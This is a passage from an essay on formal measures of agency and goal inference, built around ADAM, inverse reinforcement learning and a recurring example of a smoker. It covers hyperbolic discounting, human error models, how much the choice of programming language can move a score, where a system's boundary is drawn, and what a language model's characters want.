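We can test this suggestion on the smoker. Suppose a cigarette gives her pleasure worth 4 immediately and does harm worth 10 three days later, and she divides the value of anything *t* days away by 1 + *t*. This is a form of hyperbolic discounting, which many behavioural scientists think describes people better than discounting at a constant rate. Today's cigarette is worth 4 − 10/4 = 1.5, so she smokes it. A cigarette a week from now is worth 4/8 − 10/11, or about −0.4, so she plans not to smoke it, but when the day comes it is worth 1.5 and she does.

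If today's self reasoned that every later self would choose as she does, she would compare smoking every day with never smoking. Smoking is about 0.3 ahead over five days but about 0.2 behind over six, and it falls further behind with each added day. A superrational smoker who looked a week ahead would therefore stop. If this woman keeps smoking, her selves are not cooperating, and the suggestion fails where we most need it. It might work for someone who gives her cigarettes to a friend every Sunday.

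The problem extends beyond ADAM. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of agents that discount non-exponentially generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to identify the right policy for them.

Kosoy hopes to design an AI system that takes a person's policy and pursues the same goals much better, which she calls superimitation. She presumes that one can infer a goal more or less perfectly only as the agency score approaches infinity, but an agent with an infinite score is already optimal and can't be improved on. Anyone a program could simulate has a finite score, and Kosoy concedes that with a finite score, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively.

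Her proposed solution is to give the imitator an advantage, such as more ways to act, more information or faster computing. The imitator could then do better than the person, even if the person was already doing as well as possible with limited means. This suits goals that people miss because they lack time or knowledge, but not the smoker, who doesn't need more computing power to avoid smoking. An imitator that inferred the goal "do well and smoke" might help the smoker by finding cheaper cigarettes.

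### How people infer goals from movement

People do ascribe goals to one another, usually without much effort, so it is worth looking at which assumptions they make. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested the idea that people work backwards from actions, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

To calculate the probability of the actions, the model assumes that the agent tends to take short routes to its goal but sometimes errs. A rationality parameter β sets how often it errs, as in maximum entropy goal-directedness.

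In the first experiment, 16 participants watched a film of a dot moving through a maze with three places marked A, B and C. The experimenters told them that the dot was a member of an intelligent alien species. The film stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the dot's goal. In some mazes, a wall with a gap stood in the way. If the dot went around the wall when the gap would have been a shortcut to B, participants rated B less likely, so they were considering what the dot could have done as well as what it did.

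In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw a dot make one or more trips and predicted its route from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with four models and used cross-validation so that a model didn't score better just because it was more flexible.

| Model | Correlation, first experiment | Second | Third |
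|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule in the last row does nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment, because most paths point clearly at one place. It fails when the latest move is ambiguous but the earlier route is informative. At such points, participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the dot had gone around the wall. The changing-goal model reproduces this pattern with much the same idea as the switching prior Orseau and colleagues used for their triangle.

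The third experiment is the most relevant to simplicity. Adding a stop to the goal can explain almost any detour, so an observer needs some reason not to add one every time. The model gives a more complex goal a lower prior probability, so that goal ends up more probable than a simpler one only if it makes the observed path much more likely. People's predictions followed the same pattern. They inferred a stop when the detour was large or when trips from different starting points all passed through the same place, but not when a wall explained the bend.

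These results support a trade-off between simplicity and fit, at least in mazes. They don't show how people decide whether something has a goal, because the experimenters told participants that the dots were intelligent. All the goals were also places, and participants didn't have to consider whether an alien wanted to avoid A and was planning backwards. The experiments therefore supplied many of the assumptions that Mindermann and Armstrong say an observer needs.

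The same habits might mislead an observer about the smoker. If she goes out of her way to the tobacconist every morning, she seems to want to go there. Her friends know better because they have heard her promises and know what craving is like. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) also finds that everyday cases need more background than the mazes provided. When two people act together, a model must represent their relationship explicitly to explain what observers infer about their goals and costs.

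### Finding an operator's goals inside an AI system

A 2022 proposal would have an AI system infer what its human operator wants. In *Finding Goals in the World Model*, the system first learns a model of the world by predicting its observations, and a second program finds the operator in that model and estimates the operator's policy. The estimate can draw on everything the model has learned, including psychology and what the operator would do in hypothetical situations. For each candidate utility function U, the proposal then sets

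P(U) ∝ 2^−K(U) × 1/*p*,

where *p* is the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the operator. Taking logarithms gives log₂(1/*p*) − K(U), which is the quantity in Kosoy's variant g′ with a fixed environment prior.

According to the proposal, this formula will treat irrational behaviour as a lack of intelligence, because a utility function that included every odd habit would be too long. This holds only for some habits. Suppose writing a habit into the goal takes 10 bits. The formula treats the habit as a mistake if calling it one lowers log₂(1/*p*) by 4 bits, but as something the operator wants if calling it a mistake lowers that figure by 40 bits. Small lapses therefore count as errors, while a habit that is easy to describe but would lower the figure a lot if called a mistake, such as smoking, may count as a goal.

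According to the proposal, simplicity and intelligence probably shouldn't have equal weight, and we could find the best balance by testing it on simpler agents. This would work if humans made the same kinds of mistakes as those agents. Another suggestion in the proposal is to treat very high intelligence as less likely, because humans are capable but imperfect.

The proposal says that humans may be close enough to maximising some utility function for the method to find roughly what they want, or the method may find a simple function whose best outcomes the operator would reject. It considers the first more likely but says the question may be empirical. The search might also find things with simpler goals and much higher scores than a human, such as chess programs, evolution and even thermometers. The formula would be useful only with a separate classifier that reliably picked out the operator.

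### When the model of human error is wrong

Most work in inverse reinforcement learning deals with the unknown planner by assuming one. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, which maximum entropy goal-directedness also uses for a single choice. If the woman smokes on 80% of days, the odds are 4 to 1, which under this model implies that smoking is worth (ln 4)/β more to her than abstaining, or about 1.39 if β is 1 and 0.69 if β is 2. A mistake about β changes the size of the inferred preference but not its direction.

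*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a general version of this. If we want to recover only the order in which a reward function ranks policies, the Boltzmann model can have the wrong β but must be right in every other way. Craving causes a different kind of error, because it pushes the woman's choices steadily in one direction and the reward we infer includes that push.

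Watching her for longer only makes the model more confident. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a learner that chooses the surroundings in which an expert demonstrates a task, so that the inferred reward also works elsewhere. Choosing well reduces the number of demonstrations needed by up to a factor of five. If the expert behaves exactly as the model assumes, the error after *n* rounds is roughly proportional to 1/*n*. Otherwise there is an additional error, proportional to how far the expert falls short of that behavior, which more rounds don't remove. For example, if the total error were 100/*n* + 5, it would be 15 after ten rounds and 5.1 after a thousand.

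Better models can still help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the model improved. It is hard to know how to improve the model, and researchers have recently tried to model several specific sources of error.

People may choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many genres of film before settling on thrillers. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which option is best but may not learn how the others compare. A viewer who ends up watching only thrillers reveals little about whether comedies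 are almost as good or unbearable. If the viewer instead approaches Boltzmann behaviour with a known β, the observer can also recover how strong the preferences are. The extra information comes from assuming that how often the viewer still picks a worse option depends on how much worse it is.

People also overlook things. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driving task in which a car may slip on ice and hit a parked car, which loses the driver 100 points. A driver with a strong bias towards ignoring ice drives straight across it. If crossing carries a 20% chance of a crash and a detour loses 2 points, an observer who assumes that the driver saw the ice must conclude that the driver treats a crash as a loss of less than 10 points. But the driver may hate crashing and not have noticed the ice.

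Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and estimated their biases from 125 trips each. The estimates were more accurate for a bias towards ignoring traffic cones than for a bias towards ignoring parked cars. In their model, drivers pay attention to whatever matters most for the trip, which tends to mask a bias about something dangerous. The method also relies on knowing the driver's rewards to find the planner, so it doesn't solve the problem of finding both.

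An observer may lack information that the decision-maker had. For example, a doctor may prescribe a low dose because the patient looks frail, but nobody has recorded the frailty. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out that such gaps can make good decisions look poor and the inferred rewards misleading. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. Requiring the smallest change matters because an observer who could add any amount of missing information could presumably excuse almost any decision.

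The same problem affects the training of chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns from their choices. The usual method uses a single β for all comparisons, which treats every bias as random noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting β so that less trustworthy comparisons have less influence on the reward. If someone tends to prefer longer answers whatever their content, a low β would suit comparisons between a long answer and a short one. But someone first has to decide that the preference for length is a bias rather than part of what the person wants.

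*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) starts from a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result, and finds every reward function consistent with the behaviour and the limit. It doesn't assume any particular pattern of errors. Under a strict limit, the smoker's behaviour rules out a strong wish to stop. If the limit is loose enough to allow for her failure, that wish and the wish to smoke are both consistent with her behaviour.

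## Do the verdicts depend on how the system is described?

An observer's conclusions about the smoker depend on assumptions about human error. They also depend on the language in which we count bits and the boundary we draw between a system and its surroundings, both of which we choose before observing anything. A short proof shows a limit on how much the language can matter for ADAM, but there is no such limit on the effect of the boundary.

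### How far can a change of language move a score?

Suppose an interpreter for either of two programming languages takes 300 bits to write in the other. Switching languages then changes the length of the shortest program for anything by at most 300 bits. ADAM subtracts one such length from another, so the score can rise or fall by at most 600. It rises by 600 if the shortest rival becomes 300 bits longer while the goal and prior become 300 bits shorter. Nothing else in the formula changes, because it covers every U and M in either language. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists this limit among the easily checked properties of g.

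The table applies the limit to scores from earlier examples. Where an example fixed the prior, we keep it fixed.

| System | Score in the first language | Possible scores in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −600 to 600 |
| Toy thermostat | 0 | −600 to 600 |
| Adaptive heating controller | 5 | −595 to 605 |
| Go network, with no penalty for computation | 1,000 | 400 to 1,600 |
| Standby drug pump | 4,000 | 3,400 to 4,600 |
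| Father looking after his children | 195,000 | 194,400 to 195,600 |

The pump and the father score well above the rock in both languages. The rock, the thermostat and the adaptive controller could rank in any order, so the difference between one score of 5 and two scores of 0 means little. A single bit was enough to change the verdict on the toy thermostat. Even the Go network might rank below the rock, because two systems are certain to keep their order only if their scores differ by more than 1,200 bits.

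The 600-bit limit holds only for this pair of languages. Someone free to choose any language could pick one with a ten-bit name for the father's entire policy, which would lower his score to at most about 10. But an interpreter for that language would have to contain the policy, so writing the interpreter in an ordinary language would take about a million bits.

We could exclude such languages by requiring short interpreters, but Leike and Hutter point out that we would then have to choose which language to measure their length in. They also describe Markus Müller's attempt to find a natural choice mathematically. Müller considered how likely one machine is to simulate another, given the length of the interpreter, and looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged, but no such distribution exists.

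Switching languages can also change which goal scores highest while the score itself stays high. The smoker scored 47,000 bits for the goal of doing well and 46,992 for doing well and smoking. Switching between our two languages could easily reverse the order of those two goals, but it couldn't bring her score down to the rock's level. It also couldn't put the goal of doing well and not smoking first, because that goal scored 5,010 bits below the goal of doing well.

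### Why Legg and Hutter's measure has no such guarantee

Changing the language lengthens or shortens each world's program by a limited number of bits, as it does for ADAM. But each extra bit halves a world's weight, and Legg and Hutter's score is an expected reward between 0 and 1, so a change of a few bits can move the score across almost the whole range.

Leike and Hutter demonstrate this with a world in which going left first means no reward ever, and going right first means full reward forever. Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left. We now switch to a language that gives this world a weight of 0.999 and leaves 0.001 for all the worlds of the old language. If AIXI still uses the old language for its own prior, it scores at most 0.001 on the new measure, while a machine that always goes right scores at least 0.999.

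ADAM can't reverse the order of AIXI and "always go right" in this way. AIXI's score is infinite if its goal is demanding enough, and adding or subtracting a constant leaves it infinite, while "always go right" still scores only a few bits plus the constant. The symmetric languages of Alexander and Hutter would at least stop the second machine from scoring 0.999, because they give zero to every agent that ignores its rewards. Agents that respond to rewards would still get scores that depend on the choice of symmetric language.

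The simplified version of ADAM, with a fixed prior, can fail in the same way as Legg and Hutter's measure. Kosoy notes that its guarantee holds only if we keep the same prior when we change the language used to count bits. Suppose the new language also supplies the prior, and we are scoring a very capable reward-seeker that happens to start by going left. "Always go right" now has a higher expected reward, so the reward-seeker's credit could drop from thousands of bits to 2. The full version avoids this because it can still use the old prior, after subtracting the bits needed to describe it.

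### Where does the system end?

Abel and colleagues argue that any verdict about agency depends on a set of choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from four conditions, largely from earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on an arbitrary choice. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a precise definition of a reference frame and a formal proof to later work.

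The easiest choice to see in describing a system is where to draw its boundary. When a person feels their way along with a stick, the stick could count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Likewise, the system could be a thermostat alone, the thermostat and its heater, or both of them and the householder who sets the dial.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The energy for the fall comes from the ball and its operator. To say in general where an action comes from, we need a causal model, and the answer can depend on which variables we include. For the third condition, they point out that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. For the fourth, one observer might call a working thermostat adaptive because its output changes with the temperature, while another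 might say it never adapts because it always responds to the same reading in the same way.

ADAM requires only some of the four choices. We have to draw a boundary, because a system has no policy until we have said what its inputs and outputs are. For goals, the formula is the principle that Abel and colleagues say we need, but we still have to choose a version of it, and the choice of baseline made a large difference for the idle heater. We don't have to decide where the energy for an action came from. If we list falling as the wall's output and the ball's impact as its input, the policy "fall when hit" is short and the score is low either way. We also don't have to say which changes of behaviour count as adapting, since ADAM scores the whole policy.

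Some researchers would want a further condition on goals. *A Matter of Time* (2026) warns that if an observer can ascribe agency wherever there is a preferred state, the concept no longer distinguishes anything. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all display stable or recurrent behaviour, but the norms that govern their persistence have different origins. ADAM can rank these four by how hard they are to match at some goal, but it can't take account of the origins of those norms because a policy doesn't include its own history.

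A system's score can depend heavily on where we draw its boundary. Abel and colleagues mention a learning program built on a neural network, where the boundary could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers. The Go network scored 103,000 with a heavy penalty on computation. Suppose we draw the boundary around only its final step, which receives a number for each legal move and plays the move with the highest number. Describing that rule might take 20 bits, so no goal can give this step a score much above 20. The guarantee about languages doesn't cover this change, because the two boundaries give us two different policies even though the machine is the same.

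The same problem arises with people. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that a brain's capacity for agency isn't reduced just because the body can't carry out the actions it intends. If we count only muscle movements as outputs, a completely paralysed woman has the same policy as a rock, "always stay", and so gets the same score, but if we count the signals that leave her brain, she could score as high as anyone else.

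Kosoy leaves open where a human's inputs and outputs are. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests several possibilities, including light on the retina as input and muscle contractions as output, or voltages in neurons at the edge of the brain or of the cortex. She also asks whether inner monologue should count. She hopes her agent detector could find the boundary. The detector would need a more careful rule than choosing whatever scores highest, because that rule might pick out an orchestra and none of its players.

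Moving the boundary can also change which goal fits best. Suppose we draw it inside the smoker, so that craving is outside and sometimes moves her hand whatever the part inside decides. Any program put in her place would then smoke as much as she does. A less capable program can no longer offset its lower capability by not smoking, so adding a wish to stop lowers her score by only the 10 bits needed to state it, instead of 5,010. Adding a wish to smoke also lowers it by 10 bits, so we can no longer use the formula to determine whether she wants to stop, whereas with the old boundary we could conclude that she didn't.

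A verdict that depends on a choice can still be informative if we make the same choice for everything we compare. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to a list of stated choices, such as what counts as outside the system and how many steps ahead to look, and compares systems only when these choices match. ADAM can support such comparisons. If we draw the system boundary in the same place for two heating controllers, and their scores differ by more than a change of language could explain, then one is harder to match than the other.

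### Can we ascribe beliefs and goals to anything?

The boundary matters less if we only ask whether a goal is compatible with how a system works. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, take the boundary as given and look at a machine's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which an agent acts to earn rewards without seeing the full state of the world. Biehl and Virgo interpret each internal state as a set of beliefs about the hidden state of such a world. The interpretation is consistent if each input changes the beliefs as Bayes' rule requires and the machine always takes the best action given those beliefs and the task's rewards.

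Suppose a thermostat has two internal states, which record whether the last reading was cold or hot, and it heats after a cold reading. We could interpret the first state as certainty that the room is cold and the second as certainty that it is hot. This interpretation works if the thermostat "believes" that its thermometer is perfect and the task rewards heating a cold room and leaving a hot one alone.

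We can't interpret the thermostat as believing both that its thermometer is right 90% of the time and that the room's temperature never changes. If it started with no opinion, it should be 90% confident that the room is cold after one cold reading and about 99% confident after two. But it is in the same internal state both times, so it can't have two different levels of confidence. We could keep the 90% belief if we said the thermostat also believes that each hour's temperature is unrelated to the last, because a cold reading would then always justify 90% confidence.

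The framework rules out some beliefs and goals, but never all of them. We can always interpret a rock as facing a world with only one hidden state, in which every input is noise and every action earns the same reward. Its beliefs never need to change, and staying put is as good as any other action. The same interpretation fits every other machine. Biehl and Virgo propose to define an agent as a system together with a task that it solves, so a rock with this empty task seems to qualify. They require beliefs to be consistent but don't require them to be true, so the machine's actual surroundings make no difference.

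In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) look only at a system's behaviour. In their framework, an observer ascribes a goal and beliefs together by describing a world in which a success may or may not happen at each step. The system's aim is to maximise the chance of at least one success. Every system is optimal for some such world. If the system is deterministic, its behaviour is the only optimal one in a world, much like the twitching robot's battery world, where any departure from that behaviour makes success impossible.

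McGregor and colleagues therefore doubt Orseau and colleagues' assumption that we can, in principle, tell agents from non-agents. If being an agent means behaving optimally for some goal and some beliefs, no behaviour could show that a system isn't an agent.

Checking whether an interpretation still makes sense later doesn't rule out the silly ones either. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an interpretation makes a system's behaviour optimal now, an updated version of it will do the same at the next step. To update it, the observer has to suppose that the system hasn't succeeded yet, which is slightly odd. Suppose a man wants at least one message to reach his brother. His first attempt had a 90% chance of working, and he can't find out whether it did. If it worked, only a phone call would get a second message through, and if it failed, only a letter would. He should write a letter, because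 the second attempt matters only if the first one failed. An observer could then ascribe to him the belief that the first attempt failed, even though it probably succeeded.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't determine which interpretations are better or more natural. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that the agent believes it must do exactly what it does. A penalty for length provides part of the ranking. Under ADAM, a world built around an arbitrary policy scores about zero at best, and so does the empty task that fits a rock. A system with a score of 100,000 differs from a rock in its actual behaviour, because some much shorter goal explains it and no short program does as well at that goal.

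This answers their doubt for systems with high scores, but it doesn't separate agents from non-agents. Scores vary by degrees, and a change of language can move a thermostat across any threshold near zero. High scorers can also have several goals that fit almost equally well, as the smoker does. McGregor and colleagues would probably not mind this, since they consider it a strength of their approach that one system can have several interpretations. They suspect that the way to rank interpretations is through bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited memory and computing power. Kosoy's plan to penalise computation is similar.

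### What do a language model's characters want?

A participant in an online discussion of utility functions argued that a function can be simple and fit a system even if we can't learn from it what the system wants. The example was a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. To predict the next word of a text, a transformer computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. The participant thought one could probably write an "energy function" that is lowest when the activations are exactly the ones the network computes. This function might be about as long as the list of the network's weights. But a language model can write in the voice of a detective or a villain, and we couldn't learn what the villain wants from a function of weights and activations.

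ADAM gives this energy function very little credit. ADAM's goals are about inputs and outputs, so we would first have to restate the function in terms of the text that the network reads and writes. If the restated function is as long as the network's weights, it explains the network no better than a contrived utility function does. The objector anticipated this reply and suggested that an approximate energy function might be shorter than the full policy but still tell us little about long-term behaviour.

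Even a shorter function would give a high score only if it were hard to minimise. Suppose the approximate function takes 4 billion bits, compared with 16 billion for the weights. If a program can minimise it by calculating the activations layer by layer, and the instructions for this take 1,000 bits, then a rival program of 4 billion plus 1,000 bits does as well as the network, and the score is at most 1,000. Penalising computation wouldn't raise the score much, because minimising the function takes about as many steps as evaluating it, whereas winning at Go takes many more steps than checking who won.

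This reply doesn't cover every uninformative goal. "Predict the next word well" is hard to achieve and fairly short to state, at least if we don't count the bits needed to describe the text. It might well be the best goal to ascribe to the network, yet we wouldn't learn anything about the villain from it either. The same could be true of people, since, as another participant pointed out, some compact theory of neurons may predict all of a person's movements in terms that mean nothing to us. We would still have good reason to say that the person wants money or prestige, as long as those are the terms we can use to make predictions.

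I think the best reply is that the network and the villain are different systems. Suppose a language model plays half its chess games in the voice of a grandmaster and half in the voice of a beginner, and wins 90% of the first and 10% of the second. It wins half its games overall, which a mediocre chess program could match, so the network gets little credit for the goal of winning. If we count the instruction to write as a grandmaster as part of the system, a chess program has to win 90% of its games to match it, and the system gets much more credit for the same goal. We can use ADAM to ask what a character wants, but only after we have thought of the character and decided what counts as part of it.
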